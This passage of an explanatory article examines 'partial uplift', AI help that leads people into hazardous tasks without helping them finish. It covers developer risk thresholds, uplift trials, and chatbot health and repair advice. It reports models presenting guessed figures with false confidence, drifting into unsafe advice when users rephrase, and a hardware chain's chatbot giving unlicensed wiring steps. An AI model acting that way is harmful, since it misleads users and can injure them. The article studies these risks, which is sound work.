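# Partial Uplift and Harm from Incomplete AI Guidance on Hazardous Tasks

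## What partial uplift is and how its harm is counted

Partial uplift is help from an AI model that leads a person to start a hazardous task, or to get further into it, without making them more likely to finish. A hazardous task is one that can injure the person doing it or someone else if it goes wrong. The aim may be harmless, such as repairing the wiring at home or treating an illness without a doctor, or malicious, such as trying to make a weapon. Research on AI misuse mostly studies whether a model helps people succeed at something dangerous, and usually records unsuccessful attempts only as failures. But some of these attempts injure the person making them or a bystander, and a model may have helped the person get that far.

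### Uplift, and the partial kind

Uplift is the change in what a person can do with an AI model, compared with what the same person can do using other available sources. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make this measurable for misuse. They define "harmful capability uplift" as the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its day), beyond what conventional tools already allow. A chatbot's answer can therefore be alarming and still give no uplift, if a search engine would have turned up the same thing.

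Their measure is a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

People "without AI" still have web search, documentation and their other usual tools. A ratio of 1 means people did equally well with and without the model, and a ratio of 5 means they did five times as well with it. If people without AI score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign that the model enabled people to do something they couldn't do without it. They also recommend testing the AI alone to find out whether the person contributes anything beyond passing on the model's output.

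The ratio reflects only what evaluators count as "performance". Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, with ratios between 0.94 and 2.5 where the evaluators published enough data to calculate one. The evaluators scored criteria such as accuracy, completeness, the viability of a plan, or whether the participant finished. None scored injury, and in most of the nine they could hardly have done so, since the participants were drafting plans or answering questions.

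*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents conflicting uses of the word "uplift". RAND, a research organization, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties it to bad actors and real-world harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and then only for differences between successive model versions, with no human in the comparison. The guidelines also object that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas a "treatment effect" can be positive, zero or negative. That objection matters here because a person can get better at starting a task and be worse off for it. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues made a similar complaint after running a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025),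 they wrote that the notion "is not well defined and therefore difficult to operationalize as a measurement".

Partial uplift has no settled definition. The one given at the start describes a pattern that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial with 153 novices. The group with AI started more tasks and got further into them but did not complete significantly more. The researchers could detect this because they recorded milestones, which are intermediate steps that count as partial progress toward completing a task. The definition is awkward to apply because "without making completion more likely" is a strong condition, and a trial in which few people finish may be too small to detect a difference in completion. In practice, partial uplift will usually mean that progress increased without a measurable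 increase in completion.

### Five outcomes and two kinds of aim

A trial that records only success and failure puts very different events under one heading. It helps to separate five outcomes:

1. No attempt. The person asks or reads about the task and leaves it alone, or pays a professional.
2. An abandoned attempt. The person starts, then gives up before anything has gone wrong.
3. A harmless failure. The person carries on and does not get the result, but nobody comes to harm.
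4. A dangerous failure. The attempt misses its aim and injures someone or exposes them to serious danger.
5. Success.

A failed attempt is one that somebody began but that did not reach its aim. The term covers abandoned attempts, harmless failures and dangerous failures. These categories can overlap, so an attempt counts as a dangerous failure if someone gives up halfway through a repair and leaves live wires in the wall. The results also depend on when an attempt is taken to begin. A researcher who counts from the first question to a chatbot will find far more attempts, and a far lower share that end in injury, than one who counts from the moment somebody picks up a tool.

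Partial uplift can move people down this list without getting them to the end. A novice who cannot work out the first step is unlikely to be hurt, but with enough help to complete four steps out of ten, the same novice may be injured attempting the fifth. Advice can also reduce harm, by persuading someone to stop or by making a failure harmless when it would have been dangerous. The outcome depends heavily on what is wrong with the advice. It may leave out a needed warning, check or step (an error of omission), or it may state or recommend something wrong or harmful (an error of commission). Instructions that contain no false statements can still lead to an injury because of what they leave out.

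Harm also depends on the person's aim. When the aim is harmless, success hurts nobody, and all the harm comes from attempts that go wrong, as when a man was hospitalized with bromide poisoning after a chatbot helped him change his diet. Guidance that helps more people finish safely therefore reduces harm, as long as it doesn't lead too many new people to try. When the aim is malicious, success is usually the worst of the five outcomes, though failure may still injure the would-be attacker, a neighbor or an emergency responder. Because the competence that prevents an accident can also help complete an attack, an improvement in guidance that lowers harm in a home repair may raise it in an attack.

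### The formula

Risk analysts usually calculate harm from misuse by multiplying a few terms. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) use what they call a standard model for catastrophic terrorism, which multiplies attempt rate, success rate and severity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written at the risk-management organization SaferAI, has a more detailed version that multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of getting through every step, and the damage from each successful attack. In both models, a failed attempt adds no harm. This simplification is reasonable for economic loss from hacking, the main harm Murray and colleagues had in view, but less so for tasks that can burn or poison the person doing them.

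Adding the missing term gives:

expected harm = N × [s × Hs + (1 − s) × f × Hf]

N is the number of attempts and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Hs is the harm done by a success. The share of attempts that fail is 1 − s, f is the share of those failures that injure someone, and Hf is the harm done by an injurious failure. Setting Hf to zero gives back the standard model. Setting Hs to zero gives the case of a harmless aim, where only failures do damage. (People do sometimes hurt themselves on the way to a success. That harm goes into Hs, which is then small but not quite zero.)

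An example with invented figures shows how the terms interact. Suppose 100 people try a household task with a harmless aim without AI, 5% succeed, and 4% of the failures injure one person each. That makes 95 failures and 3.8 injuries. If a chatbot makes the task look manageable and 200 people try it, with the same rates, injuries double to 7.6. If the chatbot's advice also halves the share of failures that injure someone, the total returns to 3.8.

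| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI, same rates | With AI, safer advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Successes, at 5% | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures | 95 | 190 | 190 |
| Share of failures that injure (f) | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Injuries | 3.8 | 7.6 | 3.8 |

The injury rate per attempt (the share of attempts that end in injury) is 3.8% in the first two columns and 1.9% in the third. In the third column, each attempt is therefore half as dangerous, but just as many people are hurt as before. The gain is that five more people have finished the job.

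When most people fail, raising the success rate does little to offset the harm from extra attempts. With 200 attempts and 4% of failures still causing injury, success would have to rise from 5% to 52.5% before injuries fell back to 3.8. At low success rates, the harm depends almost entirely on how many people try and how badly the failures go.

If the aim in the example were malicious, the successes row would be the first to look at. Successes rise from 5 to 10 while the success rate stays at 5%. The ratio of success rates with and without AI would be 1, which indicates no uplift, even though twice as many attacks succeed. A change in the number of attempts therefore matters just as much as a change in the success rate to someone who cares only about completed harm.

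The example also assumes, probably too optimistically, that the second hundred people are as able as the first. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes the opposite in its model of computer intrusion. AI draws lower-skill actors toward the most demanding kinds of attack, and most of them fail, so the newcomers succeed less often than the people who were already trying. The model leaves out f because failed intrusions seldom injure anybody. But if newcomers to a physical task are also less able, so that 2% of the extra hundred succeed and 8% of their failures cause an injury (invented figures again), they add about 7.8 injuries to the original 3.8.

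### Why trials cannot measure the number of attempts

Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomized trial. They recruit volunteers, give one group an AI model and the internet, give the other group the internet alone, and compare how the two groups do. This design is good for finding out whether the model changes s, but it cannot detect a change in N, because the researchers decide N when they recruit. Hong and colleagues advertised for participants at universities, on social media and at community events, and paid them by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol. They assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, all of whom had already agreed to spend eight weeks trying.

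If researchers ran the invented example as a trial with 100 people in each group, they would find an average of 5 successes and 3.8 injuries both with and without AI. They would correctly conclude that AI makes no difference to either rate, but they would not see that injuries had doubled outside the trial.

Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is what the person would have done or used without the AI model. In a trial, the baseline is an attempt with a search engine. For many people outside the trial, it is no attempt, or a phone call to an electrician. Paying participants widens this gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on how participants perform. A wage and a bonus also give people a reason to begin, which a chatbot might do in ordinary life. Trials that let participants choose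 among several tasks, as the one by Hong and colleagues did, give some evidence on whether AI makes people more willing to start, but only for people who had already come to a laboratory.

Trials also measure f poorly, though for a better reason. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among the qualities of a good test task. They say the task should involve no hazardous materials, no probable failure should be able to create any, and observers should be present throughout. Any ethics board would insist on something similar. Researchers therefore remove the dangerous failures from both groups in advance, so a trial with no injuries reflects the choice of task more than the quality of the advice.

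The other methods for estimating N are rougher. Murray and colleagues ask experts how a model of a given ability would change the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the companion report on hacking, calls a higher chance that an attack succeeds "efficacy uplift" and a larger number of attacks "volume uplift." Its experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as numbers of actors and attempts, than for probabilities. Kempkey and colleagues judge it likely that AI-assisted planning raises both the attempt rate and the success rate of terrorist attacks, but they state that they are judging the direction of the effect, not its size. Injury surveillance, the routine collection of injury or poisoning cases from hospitals or poison centers to estimate how common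 they are, counts injuries but not the attempts behind them, so a rise could mean that more people are trying or that each attempt has become more dangerous.

### Three views

There are three main views on how to treat the failure term, and few of their proponents have debated each other directly. The first is that only completed harm should count, which keeps s × Hs in the formula and drops the rest. This fits the commitments that Vaccaro and colleagues quote from AI developers, such as OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. The second is that failed attempts are also harmful, so an injury should count whether or not the person could ever have succeeded. The third is that fuller guidance prevents more injuries than it causes, because many people will try anyway and good advice lowers f by more than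 it raises N. The case for leaving failures out depends on how much harm they do compared with completed attempts. That may be very little for a mass-casualty weapon, but failures account for nearly all the harm from a home remedy. The dispute over fuller guidance depends on facts that nobody has measured well: how many people attempt something only because a model made it look possible, what the others would have relied on instead, and whether the advice they get leaves out the warning they needed.

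## The view that completed harm is what should count

At least for chemical and biological weapons, the companies that build the most capable AI models already focus on whether an attempt would succeed, mostly in how they define risk. They set thresholds based on someone ending up with a weapon, and in trials they score a plan by whether it would work.

### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards, commits the company to guarding against "severe harms". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if its help to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "enables them to create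 known biological or chemical threats", according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that reproduces the wording. The baseline is what novices could do with the tools of 2021. A model that got novices only halfway to a weapon would not meet this definition.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds, which Anthropic restates in its system cards, the test reports it publishes when it releases a model. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the lower threshold, CB-1, as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential, and to deploy them. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons. In April 2026, CB-2 still referred to significant help for threat actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Anthropic conceded at the time that many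 models already met a literal reading of this threshold simply by making such teams more productive. Under the newer, narrower wording, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, so that the team could carry the work through from design to deployment. Anthropic thus resolved an ambiguity about partial help by tying the threshold more closely to completion.

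Google DeepMind set a similar threshold in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold was significant help that substantially increases a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes much the same approach in its draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST asks developers to measure how much a model adds to the existing risk of deliberate misuse. It notes that harm to public safety often requires someone to complete a whole chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. A footnote excludes accidental harm, so the guidance does not cover someone poisoned by a chatbot's home remedy.

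Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, places the model at CB-1 but not at CB-2, the higher threshold. Anthropic's online model summaries (2026) give the same placement to Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic places models at CB-1 as a precaution, because it cannot easily say with full confidence whether they pass that threshold. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* recounts that OpenAI also acted out of caution when it classed its 2025 product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Developers therefore do not wait for proof that a novice could finish before they treat a model as having reached the lower threshold.

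At the higher threshold, a model's failures are treated as strong evidence that it falls below the threshold. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and made scientific errors that users without relevant expertise did not notice. *Claude Mythos 5.1* got a similar verdict. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, describes that verdict as dependent on labor-intensive evaluations with human participants.

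### How a trial grades a written plan

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so developers ask them to write a plan for one. Experts then look for errors that would stop the plan from working, and a plan with such an error counts as evidence of lower risk.

Anthropic gives the most detailed numbers in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. It gave PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defense 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for producing a virus in the laboratory. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model. The version of Mythos Preview in the trial had no safeguards against harmful requests. Graders used a 96-point scale with 18 "critical-failure gates", each marking an error that alone would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 such errors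 would be notable.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average fatal errors (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. But none of them wrote a complete protocol, all but two made at least four fatal errors, and the best protocol had two fatal errors. The groups were small enough that chance could have affected the results. People using Opus 4.6 made more fatal errors than people using the older Opus 4.5, although the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day.

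Counting the fatal errors in a plan is useful because people can repair plans, even if any one of those errors guarantees failure. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a 50% chance of noticing and fixing each error, independently of the others. They would end up with a sound plan 1.6% of the time if it started with six errors, 6.3% with four, and 25% with two. A falling count is therefore a warning even while every plan still fails, which is presumably why Anthropic did not set its benchmark at zero. However, Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing the protocol and carrying it out, because the laboratory work is difficult for experts too.

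Other trials apply a looser version of the same test. Ten more biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and outside experts found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and could credibly be carried out. For Claude Mythos 5, released in mid-2026, Anthropic gave a similar task to five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. Experts stress-tested the plans and found critical gaps in all of them. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. The plans made with the model looked plausible on paper but had physics and scale problems that the model could not solve.

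These failures may not last. Anthropic also ran an exercise with a beneficial aim, asking teams to design ways to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams using Mythos 5 outscored all three teams that included specialists in plant disease. Graders estimated that the work, which the teams did in 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a repeat of the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

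### One success against many accidents

The main reason to concentrate on successes is that they cause more severe harm than failures. In the formula for expected harm, successes contribute N × s × Hs and failures contribute N × (1 − s) × f × Hf. The table below applies this formula to 1,000 attempts at each of three tasks, assuming that 10% of failures injure one person each. All the figures are invented, and deaths and injuries count equally as casualties.

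| Invented figures, 1,000 attempts | Mass-casualty weapon | Small attack | Home repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (s) | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Casualties per success (Hs) | 10,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Casualties from successes | 10,000 | 250 | 0 |
| Casualties from failures | 99.9 | 95 | 95 |
| Failures' share of all casualties | 1% | 28% | 100% |

With the mass-casualty weapon, one success does a hundred times as much harm as 999 failures combined. Doubling the share of failures that injure someone would add about 100 casualties, as would raising the success rate from 0.1% to 0.101%. An evaluator who could measure only one of the two rates should choose the success rate.

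This depends on success being a real possibility. With these severities, the two terms are equal when about one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, and below that rate failures do more harm. But estimating a lower rate takes a lot of confidence. Someone who is 99% sure that success is impossible, and gives the remaining 1% to a success rate of one in 1,000, has an expected success rate of one in 100,000. Trained scientists are also a concern, and they start with a much better chance of finishing than the novices in most trials. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

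Limited capacity for evaluation also supports this view. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold improvement, and they consider most existing trials too small. Such trials can take months, and new models appear far more often than that. Developers already limit how many they run. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, and it used only automated tests to assess the chemical and biological abilities of Haiku 5.5. If a company can run only a few trials a year, each with perhaps a dozen specialists, it is reasonable to use them for the question where a wrong answer could lead to irreversible harm.

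OpenAI has made this kind of triage a rule. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. An accident that burns one person would presumably not be severe enough to count, however often it happened.

The argument from effort is a better reason for choosing which trials to run than for choosing what to record in them. In a written-plan trial, the experts have already found the errors that would make the plan fail, and noting which of those could hurt somebody would take little extra time.

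### The missing hands-on skill

Another argument for measuring success is that most novices will fail whatever a chatbot tells them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), both argue that making biological weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice, usually alongside someone who already has it, and which written instructions convey badly. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the troubles of past weapons programs partly to conditions that kept staff from sharing and building up this knowledge. Vogel criticizes threat assessments that assume anyone could use published science.

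If they are right, a better plan changes little until a model can also supply the missing skill, and partial progress is a poor guide to danger. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is consistent with this view, since novices with AI got further but did not finish significantly more often. NIST adds that attackers often need physical infrastructure and a means of distribution, and that controls on physical materials may matter much more than the model does. Anthropic lists tacit laboratory knowledge among the factors that separate measured uplift from real-world risk. It admits that this factor is hard to quantify and is supporting longer studies of it.

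This argument is in tension with the one from severity. The more certain we are that novices cannot succeed, the smaller s becomes, and the larger the share of expected harm that comes from their failures. Someone who holds both views can say that the catastrophic risk comes from a few capable people and that the many novices matter much less. That may well be correct, but novices' accidents could still be common or serious. Hands-on skill also helps people notice that something is going wrong and stop in time, so the people least likely to succeed may also be the most likely to get hurt.

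### When a failing plan is still dangerous

Graders call an error fatal if it would make the plan fail. Such an error might only waste a month of the person's time, or it might expose them or their neighbors to something dangerous, but either way it counts as one critical failure out of 18. The scale Anthropic's experts use to rate feasibility has the same limitation. It runs from 0, for fundamental errors across several steps, to 3, for a path that a motivated expert could follow without significant changes, and it doesn't measure what would happen to a person who followed the plan as far as the error.

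Reviewers describe the kinds of errors that could plausibly injure someone. In Mythos 5.1, they found calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model also assured users that practical obstacles were not a problem, and changed its plans only when users challenged it. Anthropic observed that users who know how to question the model catch more of its errors, while other users carry them forward. With Mythos 5, chemists could not tell sourced figures from invented ones without recalculating them, because the model presented both with equal confidence. Anthropic wrote that some of Mythos 5's errors in biology would be "catastrophic if unchecked", though in context this seems to mean catastrophic for the plan.

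Such a flaw can therefore improve a model's risk rating while making its advice more hazardous to a novice. In the formula, it lowers s and may raise f. For a weapon that could kill thousands, this is still an improvement if a failure injures only the person making the attempt, but less clearly so if a failed attempt can harm many other people.

No developer seems to have answered this objection directly. The closest reply is Anthropic's statement that it focuses on the chemical and biological risks "with the largest consequences", which explains why its tests leave out smaller harms but doesn't deny that they occur. Its safeguards address the objection more practically. Because Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, it runs automated filters that try to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, whether or not the answer would have worked. If the filters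 work, a would-be attacker gets neither a workable plan nor a dangerously flawed one. Refusing also avoids the risk that correcting a dangerous error would help the attack succeed. But the filters don't protect someone who asks a chatbot about household wiring or a home remedy, because they aren't designed to block those requests.

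## The view that failed attempts are a harm of their own

Poison specialists, other clinicians and patient-safety organizations have warned that people can be hurt by following a chatbot's advice at home. They write about everyday health questions and don't discuss weapons or the thresholds that developers set, so they have taken no position on a would-be attacker who is injured in the attempt. But their reasoning extends easily to other hazardous tasks, because an injury is a harm whether or not the person could have succeeded.

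### What a poison specialist asks first

The California Poison Control System runs free phone lines where toxicology professionals advise callers. Its medical director in San Francisco, Craig Smollin, says in Lassen News' *Asking AI 'Is this dangerous?' can carry real risks* that AI assistants can explain what a substance is but cannot "safely evaluate an exposure". The risk of an exposure depends on the person's age and weight, the dose, the timing and the exact product. Many exposures turn out to be harmless and others need quick treatment, but callers often can't tell the difference. Deciding at home what to do is therefore a hazardous task itself, because a person who needs help may wait instead of getting it.

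The poison center at UVA Health makes the same case. In *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, Meghan Drummond gives the example of her own iron supplement, which is safe for her but would be dangerous for her three-year-old. She acknowledges that some models ask whether the patient is a child or an adult, but not reliably. She also thinks people trust a chatbot more than an article because it picks up their way of talking, which makes its advice feel personal even when it hasn't asked for the facts it needs to tailor that advice.

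None of this rules out automated advice. America's Poison Centers, the network of US centers, warns in *AI Medical Diagnosis* against relying on chatbots for poisonings, but its own online tool gives automated recommendations based on details of the user and the product. A chatbot could ask for similar details. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, illustrated how a model might help a patient rewrite a question to include the information needed for safety. Chatbots are also good at the part of the job that Smollin accepts they can do. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology*, a review, cites studies in which ChatGPT's explanations of poisoning were often indistinguishable from those of experts. It also notes that people who report their own poisonings may be vague about the timing, the dose and the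 substance. A chatbot that waits for the user to volunteer these details may therefore never get them.

Telling everyone to call a poison center can also endanger people, including those who never used a chatbot. Google introduced AI summaries in its French search results on July 23, 2026, and poison centers in France have since been swamped with calls about things like slightly out-of-date yogurt, according to an Agence France-Presse report, Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026). Calls in July and August rose by 22% in Toulouse and 78% in Marseille. The head of the Paris center says that at least half of callers mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or a similar tool, and that the AI had frightened them and given them the number. The Marseille center has a single line, which intensive-care doctors also use when they urgently need an antidote for a patient in a coma. Its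 director fears that delays could have grave consequences, though the report describes no patient harmed.

### The wider medical case

*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, extends the argument beyond poisoning, contending that chatbots often give "misleading or dangerous information". It cites a study of four chatbots in which some answers left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage and others included unsafe advice, such as giving water to infants. The chatbots also reassured people inappropriately, for instance by suggesting that heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history. The editorial calls for regulation, public warnings and more research, and points out that general-purpose chatbots fall outside the rules for medical devices.

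ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates patient safety, ranked the misuse of chatbots in healthcare first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. In *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, ECRI says chatbots can be valuable but warns that false or misleading answers could cause "significant patient harm". In one of its tests, a chatbot approved a placement for a surgical electrode that would have put the patient at risk of burns.

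ECRI's ranking is an expert judgment about which dangers deserve attention, so a hazard can come first without having injured the most people. Blum, in *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care*, reports that ECRI bases it on surveys of its members, literature reviews, laboratory tests and investigations of incidents. ECRI also tested only general chatbots, not those built for health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI had raised concerns about AI before, though. Healthcare Dive reports that it ranked poor governance of medical AI fifth in 2024 and AI risks first in 2025. In August 2026, ECRI (2026) expanded its network for reporting problems to capture AI errors and called for more data on them, which suggests that it does not yet know how often they hurt patients.

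### How incomplete guidance injures

This could also happen outside medicine, in an ordinary repair. Inside Retail's *Bunnings addresses 'illegal advice' from its AI chatbot* (2025) reports that a customer in Queensland asked the chatbot of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, how to replace the plug on an extension cord and got six steps in reply. In Queensland, only a licensed electrician may do that job. The Electrical Safety Office, the state regulator, warns in its *DDIY campaign comms kit* (2024) that without training there are "lots of risks you just won't know about". Bunnings said it had strengthened its safeguards, and Inside Retail mentions no injury.

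Similar instructions from another chatbot could hurt a householder, or someone else, in at least six ways. Researchers have documented the bad advice far better than the injuries it might cause.

Even if every step is correct, the householder could still get a shock if the instructions leave out a hazard that an electrician would take for granted. There is good evidence that chatbots omit warnings. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, West, Edwards and colleagues (2025) gave five emergencies to two models that are now old. Both identified every emergency correctly but scored only 1.3 and 1.5 out of 2 for the completeness of their advice. Newer models may make fewer outright errors but still leave things out. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth asked four chatbots in October 2026 a question that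 had preceded a real poisoning. None repeated the original mistake, but he judged their answers incomplete. This was one writer's informal test, and neither he nor West and colleagues followed anyone who acted on the advice.

The instructions may also fail to say when to stop. An electrician who finds certain kinds of damage will throw the cord away, but a novice following a numbered list may go on to the next step. In medicine, the equivalent is advice that doesn't tell a patient when to seek urgent care. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* cites an independent evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, treated 52% of emergency scenarios as less urgent than they were. This is evidence of the problem in health advice, but extending it to repair instructions is an inference.

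Other advice is correct in some circumstances but dangerous in others. Electrical conventions and the rules about who may do the work differ between countries, so an answer that suits one householder can endanger another. Drummond's example of iron tablets has the same problem, and she says that medicines intended for adults are among the most common causes of poisoning in children. The danger is therefore real, but we can't infer from this how often chatbots contribute to it. Safety experts at a Dutch university found a related fault in early ChatGPT answers. TU Delft's *ChatGPT* describes the fault as assuming that what is true of a population is true of each person in it.

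A wrong substitution is an error of commission. The householder lacks the right part, asks what else would do, and is given the name of something that fits but isn't safe for the job. This error has the most direct evidence of the six, because the man with bromide poisoning had replaced an ordinary ingredient in his diet after consulting ChatGPT. His case shows that wrong substitutions happen, but not that they are common, and it is only an inference that they also happen in repairs.

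Partial uplift contributes most directly to harm from failed attempts when the early steps go well. A person who would have been baffled at the start, and would have given up or called an electrician, has now taken the cord apart and feels competent. Suppose 100 people begin a task with one dangerous stage in the middle. Without AI, 20 of them reach that stage, and with AI 60 do. If 5% of those who reach it are hurt either way, injuries rise from one to three. Suppose also that five people finish in both cases, and that none of them is injured. Then the success rate is unchanged, but the share of failures that injure someone (f in the formula for expected harm) rises from about 1% to about 3%, because more people reach the dangerous stage.

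Those figures are invented, and no trial has observed the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI made extra progress, which supports the first half of the sequence. The evidence on overconfidence is less direct and doesn't involve chatbots. Registered Gas Engineer's *DIY overconfidence fuels risks, say Gas Safe Register* (2025) reports that in a survey of 2,000 adults for Britain's register of gas engineers, one in 20 thought they could install a gas boiler. Electrical Times' *DANGEROUS DIY* (2025) reports another British survey, in which 24% said that social media videos had encouraged them to try gas or electrical work. These surveys show that people overrate themselves, but they don't show that easy early steps are the reason.

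Finally, the advice may get worse as the conversation goes on. Smollin says that chatbots often start with good answers and can drift into unsafe ones when users rephrase a question. Our householder might be told to call an electrician, object that it's only a plug, and get the six steps on the third try. Smollin bases this on experience and a news report of a teenager's fatal overdose, and offers no measurements. The closest support in the *eClinicalMedicine* editorial is that ChatGPT Health's recommendations became less urgent when family or friends played down the symptoms. That finding is about how a case is described, and the length of the conversation could matter more or less.

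Any of these mistakes can also leave a cord that works but is unsafe. The householder would consider the repair a success and put the cord away, and the next person to use it may get the shock. If the aim was a safe cord, the repair was a dangerous failure from the day it was finished, but a study that recorded only whether the job was done would count it as a success.

### The mushroom guide

People were injured by following printed instructions long before chatbots existed. In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts in the United States used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, alleging that the book misled readers about how to recognize the deadliest species. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected all their claims in an opinion by Judge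 Joseph Sneed.

The readers first argued that the book was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it took all reasonable care. Sneed replied that this law deals with tangible things such as tires and insecticides. A book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas are not, and making people pay for mistaken ideas when they were not at fault could deter them from writing. The readers offered to limit the rule to books of instructions for inherently dangerous activities. Sneed thought it was impossible to draw that line because ideas of all kinds are closely tied to action.

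The plaintiffs' stronger argument compared the mushroom guide to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. Sneed answered that the charts were technical tools, like a compass, while the guide was like a book about how to use a compass. He added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a tool.

The negligence claim failed because Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, and the court held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. The court also declined to require a warning that the book was incomplete, since the publisher could not know what to warn about without investigating the book's contents, which it had no duty to do.

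Sneed cited similar decisions about a student injured by a textbook science project, a nursing student who treated herself with a remedy from her textbook, and readers hurt in an explosion while following a book on metalsmithing. None of those publishers was liable either. The Daily Journal (2024) reported that a Los Angeles judge reached the same conclusion about publishers' duties that year.

These cases offer only limited guidance on chatbots. The court decided who should pay for the injuries, and it gave great weight to free expression. It did not hold that the book was accurate or that the injuries didn't matter. A chatbot developer also differs from Putnam because it builds and tests the system that produces the text, and that system can ask the reader a question before answering. Whether courts will treat a chatbot's output like a book or like a compass is a separate legal question,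 which lawsuits such as the one in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* may help settle. Meanwhile, mushroom books have raised almost the same problem again. Fortune's *AI written mushroom hunting guides sold on Amazon potentially deadly* (2023) reported that a British foraging guide had found serious flaws in mushroom books that he suspected were written by AI.

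### Are these harms small and self-inflicted?

One might reply that these accidents are minor next to a mass-casualty attack, and that people who ignore professional help bring them on themselves.

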